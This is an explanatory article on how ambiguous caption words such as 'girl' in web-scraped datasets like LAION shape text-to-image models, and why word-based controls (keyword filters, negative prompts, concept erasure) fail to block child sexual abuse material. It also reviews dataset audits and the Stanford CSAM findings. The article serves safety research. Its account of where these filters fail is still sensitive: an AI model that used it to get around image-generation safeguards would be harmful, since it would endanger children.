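# Ambiguous words in image captions and the limits of safety rules written in words

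## How image generators learn from captions, and what safety rules in words are

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL-E. Developers train such a model on very many images, each paired with a short text called a caption. The captions in the large public training sets came from the web, where people had written them for other purposes. Many everyday words in those captions have more than one meaning. For example, a "crane" can be a bird or a machine, and a "bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Other words, such as "girl", apply to both children and adults.

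This ambiguity matters for safety because many of the controls on image generators are also written in words. A developer who wants a model never to produce a certain kind of image has to specify which kind, usually in ordinary language. The most serious case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). If the words for the prohibited content are unclear, and the model learned its vocabulary from equally unclear captions, the control may miss some of what it should stop or block many harmless images.

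### From web page to training pair

Most web captions begin as alt-text, a description that a page's author attaches to an image in the page's code. Screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index the image. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites research showing that even reputable, busy websites supply alt-text for only about half of their images, and that some of it misrepresents the image or contains little more than a file name. Even careful alt-text relies on its surroundings. On a page about building sites, nobody needs to add that the crane is a machine, but a training set includes the alt-text without the rest of the page.

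Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe the process in enough detail to follow one image through it:

1. Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web, publishes a snapshot of about three billion pages roughly once a month. Software searches the code of those pages for images with alt-text and stores each image's address next to its text.
2. A language detector sorts the texts into English, other languages and texts with no clear language, which are often names of products or places.
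3. The software downloads the images. It discards any pair with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, along with redundant and potentially malicious files.
4. CLIP, a model that OpenAI had already trained to match images with texts, turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers (vectors). The software computes their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the vectors point the same way. English pairs below 0.28 drop out, and so do other pairs below 0.26.

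The last step, which checks whether a text fits its image, removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs. An ambiguous text can fit very different images, as "crane" fits both a photograph of the bird and one of the machine. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how the same kind of filter shaped DataComp, another web-scale collection.

Three datasets recur in research on this subject. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of the same name, released as about 413 million pairs of image links and texts, with a similarity between image and text of at least 0.3. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, and supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion. Conceptual Captions 3M is much smaller and cleaner. Google's *Conceptual Captions* page lists about 3.3 million pairs, for which an automatic pipeline filtered alt-text and rewrote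 it into captions of about ten tokens (words or punctuation marks) each.

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, withdrew the dataset in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected CSAM in it. LAION (2024) then released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs.

Some developers of recent models no longer rely on alt-text. In *Lens*, the Microsoft Lens Team (2026) calls web captions short, underspecified and sometimes wrong. The team trained its model on 800 million images with new captions written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, averaging 109 words. The discussion of alt-text below therefore applies most directly to models from the LAION period and to those that still learn from raw web captions.

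### What each part of the model learns

A model like Stable Diffusion has three parts. The text encoder turns a prompt into numbers. The autoencoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers and expands that array back into an image. The image-generating network produces a new compressed image based on the encoded prompt. The model learns word meanings in the text encoder and the image-generating network, which are usually trained on different data.

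CLIP supplied the text encoder for Stable Diffusion. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web whose text contained at least one of 500,000 search terms. The core of that list was every word that occurred at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They trained the model on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N × N possible combinations of image and text, but only N are real pairs. An image encoder and a text encoder, both trained from scratch, learn to give the real pairs a high cosine similarity and the other N² − N combinations a low one.

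CLIP's text encoder learns whatever about the word "crane" helps match a caption to the right picture in a batch. Identical captions get identical vectors, whatever their images show. The encoder can distinguish the bird from the machine only by the neighbouring words, as in "crane over the marsh" and "crane on the dock".

The image-generating network learns to remove noise. In each training step, the software takes a compressed image z, adds random noise ε of a randomly chosen strength t, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image z_t and the caption y. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, train the network to minimise

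E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

Here τ(y) is the encoded caption, ε_θ is the network's prediction, and E is the average over training pairs, noise and noise strengths. The caption reaches the network through cross-attention, which lets each region of the image draw on the most relevant parts of the text. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, using the prompt in place of the caption.

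The squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of everything compatible with its input. Suppose that half of the images captioned "crane" show birds and half show machines. The network learns to associate the word with both kinds of picture. At the noisiest stage, the caption gives it no reason to favour either, and chance in the starting noise strongly influences which one appears.

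Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder together with the image network. Stable Diffusion, which grew out of their work, instead uses a frozen CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the image network trains, as *LGTM* (2026) notes. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) argue for freezing in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced Imagen. Text without images is far more plentiful than captioned images, so a language model trained on text alone learns from a much wider range of usage. Freezing also saves computation, because developers can encode every caption once, before training the image network. In the paper's experiments, enlarging the frozen language model improved the images more than enlarging the image network did.

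Most systems still follow that reasoning, although the encoders have changed. Early systems mostly used CLIP or T5, a Google language model, according to *GRAN-TED* (2025), and later ones use large language models. Lens uses a frozen 20-billion-parameter language model, GPT-OSS, and trains only the image network. The experiments in *CAPEval* (2026) also train only the image network, using text encodings computed beforehand.

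In a system of this kind, a word's meaning comes from two sources. The encoder's vector for "crane" reflects the text that someone else trained the encoder on, perhaps years earlier, and the link from that vector to pictures comes from the captions in the new training set. The image network cannot alter the vector, but its cross-attention layers have trainable weights, so it can learn which parts of the vector to use.

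A good image generator doesn't need a pretrained encoder, though one is convenient. Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, point out that early systems such as DALL-E and GLIDE learned language from image-text pairs alone. Their model, Halcyon, does the same with 100 million pairs. Its 1.6-billion-parameter version scored 35.3 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A comparison system with a pretrained language model scored 41.0 and needed 275 times as much computation in total. A model like Halcyon learns what words mean only from its image-text pairs, so any fault in the captions should matter more.

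### The legal definition of CSAM

CSAM means sexually explicit depictions of a person under 18. American federal law still uses the term "child pornography". Section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines it to cover three kinds of images: those whose production involved a real minor, computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable from" images of a real minor, and images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part in sexually explicit conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. That test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, though the legal status of fictional depictions varies by country.

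The European Union has its own definitions, in Directive 2011/93/EU. INHOPE, the international association of reporting hotlines, explains in its guide *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that the EU's AI Act has used these definitions since 2 December 2026 to prohibit certain AI systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. In *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), the European Parliament announced an agreement in June on a forthcoming update to the directive that adds new technological offences.

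*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) splits the American definition of CSAM into two concepts, "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". Both concern what an image shows, and a caption may mention neither. The split is useful for designing controls because image generators can combine things they have only seen separately. Removing all CSAM from the training data is therefore not enough if the data still contain children in some images and adult sexual content in others. For this reason, the child-safety group Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

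### Safety specifications in words

A safety specification in words is any control that names the prohibited content in ordinary language. It takes four main forms. The examples in the table use a harmless target, a child wearing glasses. For ethical and legal reasons, Creţu and colleagues chose this target as a stand-in for CSAM in their experiments.

| Form | Harmless example | Who writes it | Where it acts |
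|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Drop training pairs whose caption contains "child" | Dataset builders, often with advice from child-protection groups | Training data, or users' prompts |
| Negative prompt | "glasses", entered as something to leave out | The user, or the developer of an application | One image request at a time |
| Erasure target | "child wearing glasses" | A developer or researcher who modifies a trained model | The model's weights |
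| Written policy | "Do not generate images of children wearing glasses" | Companies, child-safety organisations, legislators | The people and systems that apply the rule |

LAION built the keyword filters for Re-LAION-5B from terms that child-protection organisations recommended. It removed an image-caption pair with flagged text only if an image classifier also gave the picture a very high score for unsafe content. LAION also ran a check that didn't rely on words. It compared its links with about 16 million hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known abuse images and their addresses, and removed 2,236 matches. Hashes avoid the ambiguity of words, but they only match material that somebody has already found.

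Negative prompts build on a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one noise prediction with the prompt, ε(z, c), and another without any text, ε(z). Saharia and colleagues combine them as

w · ε(z, c) + (1 − w) · ε(z)

When the weight w is above 1, the second term is negative, so the result moves towards the prompt and away from the prediction made without text. A negative prompt replaces the empty text with a description of the unwanted content, so the image moves away from that description instead.

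Concept erasure changes the model itself so that it stops producing a named concept or replaces it with something else. *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?* (2025) examines methods that replace the concept. A written policy is the broadest form of safety rule and can contain definitions and exceptions. Examples include statutes and the recommendations from Thorn and All Tech Is Human.

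These controls process words differently. A keyword filter compares strings of letters, regardless of their meaning. Negative prompts and erasure targets given as text pass through the model's own text encoder, so their meaning depends on what the encoder learned. A policy depends on the judgement of the person or other AI model applying it.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on wording joins the training process to these controls:

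1. Everyday words are ambiguous. Some have several meanings, and some leave a person's age open.
2. Captions inherit that ambiguity, because people wrote them in everyday words and the training set discards the page that made the meaning clear.
3. Models bind the mixed meanings to the word. The result is entanglement, a learned link between two concepts that makes it hard to call up or remove one without affecting the other.
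4. Ordinary prompts therefore bring out prohibited content. An ordinary prompt is one that neither asks for such content nor aims to obtain it.
5. Controls that name the content rely on the same words and inherit the fault.

Ambiguous captions link prohibited content to innocent requests, and neither users nor developers can prevent a model from producing that content by wording alone.

Each step needs its own evidence. Captions could contain many ambiguous words and the model could still keep their meanings separate, since "crane" seldom appears without words such as "nest" or "harbour" nearby. A model could also mix two meanings of a word without an ordinary prompt ever producing anything prohibited, for instance if the prohibited meaning is rare in the training data or a filter removed it. The claim about controls could be true even if the claim about ordinary prompts is false, because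 a keyword list can miss an image whose caption doesn't state anyone's age, regardless of what the model has learned about the words.

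## Words with several meanings and words that leave age open

The argument's first premise, that everyday words are ambiguous, covers several things that linguists distinguish. "Bat" has two unrelated meanings, and a reader can usually tell from the neighbouring words which one the writer meant. "Student" has one main meaning, which does not specify the student's age. A control that analyses captions more carefully can therefore help with "bat", but it can help with "student" only if another word or the image gives the age.

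### Homonymy, polysemy, vagueness and association

"Bat" is a homonym, a single form with unrelated meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) shows how such a word can make an argument invalid: Babe Ruth owned a bat, bats have wings, so Babe Ruth owned something with wings. The entry also explains several tests for ambiguity. The standard source for these tests is a 1975 paper by the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock.

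One way to test whether a word has several meanings is to see whether it can be both true and false of the same thing. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true of a riverside. "Aunt" fails this test because it has one meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, so "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" can't be true of anyone. Another test is to use the word once with both meanings. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke because "light" would have to mean "pale" and "not heavy" at once.

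These tests can show that a word has two meanings, but not whether those meanings are related. The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested checking that in other languages, which are unlikely to repeat an accident of English. German, for instance, translates "bat" as "Fledermaus" for the animal and "Schläger" for the sports equipment. Different translations don't prove that a word has two meanings, though. Croatian has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, but the English word "uncle" covers both with one meaning.

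Polysemy is when a word has several related senses. In an example from teaching notes at Humboldt University of Berlin, "glass" means the contents in "I drank the glass" and the vessel in "I broke the glass". A useful sign of polysemy is that other words have senses related in the same way, as when people drink a bottle or break one.

The joke test is less reliable for related senses. "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds normal, although the thing on the shelf is one copy and the bestseller is the text. Several philosophers have concluded from such sentences that the tests fail for polysemy. Liebesman and Magidor (2022) disagree in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*. They argue that the sentence is a fair test only if it forces "book" to take two senses at once, and it may not, because a text can itself count as being on the shelf when a copy is there. They accept that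 this makes the tests harder to apply than people had thought, and they warn that a sentence can sound odd just because it mentions two very different things together.

"Young" poses a different problem because it has borderline cases. It clearly applies to a child of five and not to someone of ninety, but people don't stop being young on a particular birthday. A word is vague if nobody can find the point where it stops applying when the case is changed a little at a time. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* describes vagueness as uncertainty about what a term means. The American legal definition of CSAM, by contrast, has an exact age limit of 18.

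A word can also leave out a detail without being vague. LibreTexts' *Lexical ambiguity* gives the example of "cousin", which applies to both men and women. In *Sense individuation*, Geeraerts suggests checking what a listener might ask. Someone who hears "neighbour" may wonder whether the person is a man or a woman, but would not ask which sense the speaker meant. Someone who hears a person described as "plain" might well ask whether that means "ugly" or "unsophisticated". Some linguists also call the missing detail in "cousin" vagueness, but one more fact settles a cousin's gender, whereas knowing a person's exact age doesn't settle whether they are young.

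A word can be associated with something that isn't part of its meaning. The test is whether denying the associated thing produces a contradiction. "Playground" brings children to mind, but "The playground had no children in it" is consistent. Photographs of playgrounds often show children, so a model trained on image-caption pairs may learn to connect the two. A developer who checked only dictionary meanings would miss that connection.

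The contradiction test gives different results for four common words for people:

| Word | Test sentence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Kid | "Her kids aren't kids. The younger one is 40." | Two senses, "offspring" and "child" (and "young goat" besides) |
| Baby | "The baby of the family isn't a baby. He's 30." | Two senses, "youngest member" and "infant" |
| Student | "She's a student, but she isn't a student." | Normally a contradiction, so one meaning that leaves age open |
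| Girl | "The new girl in accounts isn't a girl. She's 45." | Acceptable, which points to two senses, though other tests disagree |

Knowing which sense of a word is meant doesn't always reveal a person's age. Even when "kid" clearly means a young person rather than a goat or somebody's offspring, people use it for both toddlers and 20-year-old athletes. "Student" can suggest different ages to different readers, because British speakers have traditionally contrasted university students with school pupils, while Americans use "student" for both.

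### One meaning of "girl", or two

The test sentence about the girl in accounts relies on the philosopher W. V. Quine's criterion that a word has more than one sense if it can be clearly true and clearly false of the same thing. By that standard, "girl" has a broad sense that covers some adult women and a narrow sense, "female child", that excludes them.

A test that goes back to Aristotle suggests instead that "girl" has a single meaning with a vague boundary. The test counts how many definitions a word needs, where each must be as general as possible while still distinguishing the word from others. "Young female person" covers both a six-year-old and a woman of 22, but it doesn't fit the 45-year-old in accounts very well. "Female person" would include her, but would no longer distinguish "girl" from "woman".

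Geeraerts finds the same conflict in "dog", which can mean any dog or only a male one. "Lady is a dog, but not a dog" can be true if Lady is a female dog, which suggests two senses. But the general definition of a dog also covers male dogs, so by the Aristotelian test the word has only one. Linguists call such words autohyponyms because the narrow reading is a kind of the broad one.

Koskela (2014), in *Inclusion, Contrast and Polysemy in Dictionaries*, studied twelve words that have both a broad and a narrow reading. "Shoe" can include boots or contrast with them, and "cup" can include mugs or contrast with them. "Girl" wasn't among the twelve, but it follows the same pattern, since it can include young women or contrast with "woman". Koskela checked seven English dictionaries, and only 30 of the 84 entries listed the two readings as separate senses. All seven dictionaries did so for "dog"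 and none did for "shoe". A developer who used a dictionary to find ambiguous words would therefore miss many of this type.

Koskela then searched the British National Corpus for places where the two words of a pair occurred within nine words of each other. There, each of the twelve words usually had its narrow reading, as in "shoes and boots". Searching this way makes that result more likely, because someone who mentions both shoes and boots is probably distinguishing them. But the results do show that the narrow readings are well established, even those that dictionaries leave out. The phrase "women and girls" makes the same kind of contrast.

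There is still a reasonable case for a single meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice advised that "senses are not to be multiplied beyond necessity", and listeners can often infer a narrow reading. Someone who hears "I've hurt my finger" assumes that it wasn't the thumb, because the speaker would otherwise have said "thumb". Similarly, a listener may take "girl" to mean a child because the speaker didn't say "woman". Koskela replies that such reasoning should work in every language, yet German "Finger" doesn't exclude the thumb in this way. At least some of these narrow readings must therefore be conventions that speakers learn along with the word.

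"Cow" is perhaps a better comparison for "girl" than "dog" is. People call a mixed herd "cows", but "A bull is a cow" sounds wrong. The adult reading of "girl" is also stronger in some phrases than in others. "A night out with the girls" can describe women of fifty, but "A woman of fifty is a girl" sounds false. Dictionaries recognise the adult use. InsideHook's *Why You, A Man, Shouldn’t Refer to Adult Women as “Girls”* (2021) notes that Merriam-Webster labels it "sometimes offensive". Koskela prefers to place such words on a scale between ambiguity and vagueness, and "girl" seems to belong somewhere in the middle.

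How much context can help an image generator depends on whether "girl" has two senses or one broad meaning. If it has two senses, a longer caption may show which one the writer intended. If it has one broad meaning, the writer may have had no particular age in mind, and even a perfect reader of the caption would learn nothing about age from the word.

### How often "girl" means an adult

The tests so far depend on people's judgements about invented sentences. A corpus, a searchable collection of real texts or transcripts, shows what people write and say.

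Robert Sigley and Janet Holmes made the most direct comparison of "girl" and "boy" in 2002, using five corpora of about a million words each from New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom. They found that "girl" was three times more likely than "boy" to refer to an adult, according to Horton's *A Corpus Analysis of Girl and Boy in Spoken Academic English* (2018). The ratio would be the same whether 3% of uses of "girl" and 1% of uses of "boy" referred to adults or 60% and 20% did, so it doesn't show how common the adult use is. The researchers traced changes in usage between 1961 and 1991, so the results largely describe English from before the web.

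The finding about the word "young" may matter more for safety. "Young boy" never meant an adult, but "young girl" generally meant a teenager or a woman in her twenties. Adding "young" to "girl" therefore doesn't show whether the person is under the legal limit of 18.

Job titles follow a similar pattern. Holmes and Sigley describe titles like "delivery boy" as referring to junior jobs a teenager could do, and people seldom use them for grown men. An "office girl" can be in her teens or eighty years old, because the title refers to her rank, not her age. Sigley and Holmes also found that writers often use "girl" to mean "girlfriend".

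Horton cites research by Carmen Rosa Caldas-Coulthard and Rosamund Moon (2010) and by Charlotte Taylor (2013) for the view that calling a woman a "girl" often passes without offence, while calling a man a "boy" is an insult. But in a YouGov survey, 72% of Britons thought it generally acceptable for men to call each other "boys", and 68% thought it fine for women to call men that. The friendly plural may differ from calling one man a "boy". The survey measured attitudes, not usage, but it suggests that "boys" can leave age open too.

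### The company the words keep

Researchers also study collocates, the words that appear near another word more often than expected by chance. Gesuato's *The company women and men keep* (2003) compared "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man" in books and news publications from the Cobuild corpus, a large collection of English. The 50 strongest collocates of "girl" included words for age, such as "little" and "teenage", and words for attractiveness, such as "pretty". The collocates of "boy" also covered age, but had more to do with size, games and organised groups such as scouts.

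Gesuato then sampled 100 lines for each word and examined the descriptions that came before it. Words for beauty accompanied "girl" four times as often as "boy", while words for intellectual ability accompanied "boy" three times as often as "girl". "Married" was among the strongest collocates of "girl", and Gesuato suggests that writers may sometimes have used "girl" for women who were not very young. A list of collocates can't confirm this, since it doesn't show whom each line describes. Finding out how often "girl" means an adult requires reading the passages and judging each person's age, which some passages don't indicate.

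The use of "girl" also varies with the type of publication. Caldas-Coulthard and Moon compared *The Sun*, a British tabloid, with several more serious British newspapers and found that "girl" was three times as frequent in *The Sun*. Both kinds of paper described women and girls in terms of appearance and sexuality, but the tabloid did so more openly. A model trained mainly on text like *The Sun* would therefore learn from quite different uses of "girl" than one trained on the other papers.

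Horton's counts show how much a single source can skew word frequencies. In MICASE, a corpus of about 1.8 million words of speech from the University of Michigan, "girl" and "girls" occurred 231 times, against 130 for "boy" and "boys". But 87 of the 142 uses of "girls" came from one women's studies lecture, and another 10 came from a panel on women in science. Without those two events, the frequencies for the two sexes were close. Some uses of "boy" did not refer to a person, as in "oh boy". Web-scale datasets are far larger, but they may have the same problem if one shop or website supplies thousands of nearly identical captions.

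### Other languages

English captions make up less than half of LAION-5B, so findings about English captions don't cover most of its text. Words that seem equivalent in two languages may cover different ages. Swedish, for example, has both "flicka" and the more colloquial "tjej" for "girl", and speakers use "tjej" more readily for young women. Translating both words as "girl" loses that distinction.

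Danish also uses its word for "girl" for adult women. Hansen and Blom (2017), in *12-talspigerne i medierne*, studied how the Danish media use the label "12-talspiger", literally "girls who get 12s", the top mark in Danish schools. The label is applied to high-achieving girls and women throughout the education system. Like "office girl", it describes the person's position and leaves her age open. These examples show that the problem exists outside English, but not how common it is in any other language.

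### From corpora to captions

These corpora all consist of connected language, such as books, newspapers and speech. Alt-text is usually much shorter, often commercial, and frequently written with search engines in mind. The corpus findings show that words such as "girl" can leave a person's age open, but the figures may not apply to captions.

The shortness of captions probably makes the uncertainty worse. Writers of ordinary prose often give an age when it matters. In Gesuato's data, most phrases that began "girl of" gave an age, as in "a girl of four", and only three described something else. A caption of a few words may have no room for an age, and the dataset leaves out the page that might have given it.

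Product labels can also mislead, because they may describe the product and not the person in the picture. *beer man and beer girl* (Wade, 2015) gives two examples from American costume sellers. One pairs "beer man" with "beer girl". The other is a flyer showing a boy and a girl in police costumes, labelled "policeman" and "police girl". In the flyer, "man" describes a child's outfit, so even a word that normally means an adult doesn't guarantee that the picture shows one. Two examples can't establish how common this is, but studies of ordinary prose would miss this problem with captions.

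Sellers have a reason to use the words that customers type into search engines, whether or not those words describe the person in the photograph. A clothes shop might put both "women" and "girls" in the alt-text for one jacket, which would weaken the connection between each word and an age. But the web also has many family photographs, school pages and children's clothes shops, where "girl" nearly always means a child. Captions as a whole could therefore contain a larger or smaller share of adult uses than the corpora do.

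An image can supply the age that its caption leaves out. A photograph of a five-year-old shows that she is a child even if the caption says only "girl". But many photographs of people in their late teens don't show whether they have turned 18, and if the caption doesn't give an age either, it remains unclear whether the person is legally a minor.

Usage on adult websites is the most uncertain. None of the corpora described here was designed to sample those sites' titles or tags, so the share of "girls" who are adults in a newspaper or a lecture is a poor guide to usage there. That usage also matters most to the argument, because it determines how often a model learns a word for children from sexual images of adults. Only counts from the captions themselves, matched with the images, can measure how often this happens.

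## What audits of web-scraped captions have found

Researchers audit a dataset's captions by counting how often certain words or kinds of content appear, alone or together, in the captions and images. Much of this work concerns LAION's datasets, because LAION published its links and captions while many companies keep their training data private.

### How a caption audit works

LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, has over two billion image-caption pairs, so auditors usually work with a random sample. For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues sampled 12.8 million of its captions, enough to estimate a rate of about 0.3% to within 0.003 percentage points. But random samples are almost useless for very rare content. Investigators confirmed about 1,000 links to CSAM in all of LAION-5B, and a random sample of 12.8 million pairs would contain about two of them.

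Auditors also need a way to recognise what they are looking for. The main methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | Captions that contain a chosen word | Content that the caption doesn't name, and the sense in which the writer used the word |
| Text classifier | Captions similar to its training examples, such as hateful ones | Anything visible only in the image |
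| Image classifier | People, nudity, apparent gender or age | Unclear or unusual pictures |
| Exact hash | Identical copies of known illegal files | New material and any copy that someone has altered |
| Perceptual hash | Known illegal images, even after small changes such as resizing | New material |

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes at this scale. LAION's image classifier scores each picture from 0 to 1 for being "not safe for work" (NSFW), a label mainly for sexual content. It correctly classified 96.1% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images. The same error rate across LAION-2B-en would mean about 90 million wrong labels. The accuracy figure doesn't separate missed sexual images from false alarms.

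### Everyday words and sexual content

In 2021, Birhane and colleagues tested a public search page for the newly released LAION-400M dataset. Searches for innocent words, including "big", "small" and "aunty", returned pornographic images. The page used CLIP to find images with vectors close to that of the search word, so the results may have reflected CLIP's own associations more than the captions.

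The researchers therefore searched the captions directly for three words. They counted how many of the matching image-caption pairs also had one of seven suspicious terms in the caption or the image's web address, and compared the result with LAION's own NSFW tags.

| Word | Captions | Share with a suspicious term | Of those, share that LAION tagged "unlikely" to be NSFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
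| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

Birhane and colleagues took the last column as a sign that LAION's tags were unreliable. The figures may also reflect their word list, which included the ambiguous words "hot" and "adult" along with explicit terms. A caption containing "adult nun costume" would count as suspicious. If the search also matched parts of longer words, it would have found "hot" in "photo" and "hotel". The researchers acknowledged that the method was crude, and the percentages don't reliably measure how much pornography accompanied each word.

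The result for "nun" still matters because the word has no sexual sense. If pornographic sites use it to describe a costume or a character, its link to sexual content comes from association, like the link between "playground" and children. Identifying which sense of the word a caption uses would not remove that link. The researchers also found harmless images whose captions combined an accurate description with explicit tags.

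Words for groups of people can have the same problem. Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2023), in *SoUnD Framework*, examined terms for sexual identities in LAION-400M, using one classifier for caption topics and another for sexual content in images. Many of the terms were strongly associated with sexual topics. The most frequent topic for "heterosexuality" was "LGBT Porn", apparently because the word labels a genre of video. Removing sexual content could therefore remove nearly half the occurrences of some identity terms, so the model would have fewer ordinary examples to learn from than the raw counts. The researchers present this as a toy example and give no accuracy figures for the classifiers.

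### Hateful captions and unsafe images

For their 2023 audit, Birhane and colleagues measured hateful text with pysentimiento, an open-source classifier. It gives each caption three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets particular people and that it is aggressive. They defined the "hate content rate" as

100 × (captions with at least one probability above 0.5) / (captions in the sample)

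The rate was 0.298% in 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% in 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. Even allowing for sampling error, the larger dataset's rate was at least 12% higher. The larger dataset also had a lower similarity threshold, so size may not be the only cause.

The researchers then checked whether hateful captions accompanied images that LAION's classifier scored as unsafe, and found a weak link. The correlation with the image score was 0.227 for hateful text, 0.215 for targeted text and 0.076 for aggressive text, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

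About 6% of the images with an NSFW score of at least 0.5 had a caption that was probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of the other images. A hateful caption therefore makes an unsafe image more likely, but removing every image with such a caption would leave about 94% of the unsafe images in place. An image filter would miss some harmful captions, because some described sexual violence against women although their images were inoffensive.

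These figures don't show how well a filter for sexual words would work. Pysentimiento was trained to detect misogyny and racism, and a caption can describe a pornographic image without expressing either.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, made the first systematic attempt to measure how much CSAM LAION-5B contained. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the investigation began because the AI researcher Alex Champandard had found an image with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child exploitation material.

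Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel about the method in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. The first sample, based on a tip, produced no matches. Thiel's team then selected the images most likely to be illegal and sent their links to PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual-hash service. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may legally view such material, checked the matches. A similarity search and a classifier from Thorn found more candidates, including some not on any list of known images. The Stanford researchers never looked at the images.

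Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. The sources included mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, so models trained earlier may have learned from images the team could not retrieve. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be two to five times what the team found, but called this a gut feeling.

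LAION withdrew both LAION-400M and LAION-5B. It later removed 2,236 links and called that number a strict upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead. The bound covers only images already on the lists of known material, and LAION used exact hashes, which fail if someone has resized or otherwise altered a file. Thiel's higher estimate is therefore compatible with LAION's bound.

LAION published two versions of the cleaned dataset. For the first, its combined filter on keywords and images removed about 65 million pairs. For the second, it lowered the NSFW score threshold to 0.45 to exclude most sexual content, bringing the total removed to about 176 million pairs. LAION concluded that filters alone can't reliably keep CSAM out of web-scale datasets and recommended that other developers also use hash lists from child-protection organisations.

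Cleaning the dataset doesn't change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Thiel praised the improvements but wanted those models withdrawn. Runway ML removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, at about the same time.

The investigation provides little evidence about captions, because its counts don't show which words accompanied the illegal images. But Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's original keyword filter had worked poorly, partly because some keywords named legal concepts that an image model doesn't recognise. The Stanford report, as 404 Media quotes it, concluded that the abuse images probably had some influence on the models beyond their ability to combine concepts learned separately.

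Even specialists had difficulty judging age. The Canadian centre's categories included images whose subjects might have been minors or adults, so no filter that relies on appearance could classify them with certainty.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, set out to label every visible person in the dataset. They used a copy from September 2022 that still had 90.7% of the original pairs, and proceeded as follows:

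1. YOLO11, an object-detection model, drew a box around each person it found, about 277 million in all. The researchers accepted doubtful detections so that they would miss fewer people.
2. They discarded any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels were unreliable below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. Three AI models labelled the people in a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, and used 80% of them to train a smaller classifier.
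4. The smaller classifier labelled all the boxes. The researchers trained another in a similar way to label perceived race or ethnicity.
5. A further model wrote a description of each person.

A human annotator checked the boxes in 200 images and found them correct in 82.5% of the images. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the detector had missed someone. The gender classifier labeled 97.2% of the test boxes correctly, but these were probably easier than average because the three models had agreed on most of them. Its accuracy on two other datasets was 95% and 90%.

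Two people also labelled 648 of the images. The classifier never labelled someone a woman whom they had labelled a man, or vice versa, although it sometimes guessed from clothing when a person was mostly hidden. Agreement was lower on race and ethnicity. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the classifier agreed with the annotators at 0.638, and the annotators agreed with each other at only 0.654.

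About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. Only 17% of the images with people showed both men and women, which makes it easier for a model to connect a caption's words with one gender.

The researchers searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the dataset. The share was 57% higher for men, 51% higher for people the classifier labelled Black, and 206% higher for those it labelled Middle Eastern. The search didn't distinguish between a word's meanings, so "criminal" could describe the person in the picture or come from "criminal lawyer".

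Captions for images of women were more positive than those for images of men. Among captions that weren't neutral, 21% were negative for women, compared with 33% for men. This is consistent with the finding that some captions are violently misogynistic, because those are a tiny share of the total.

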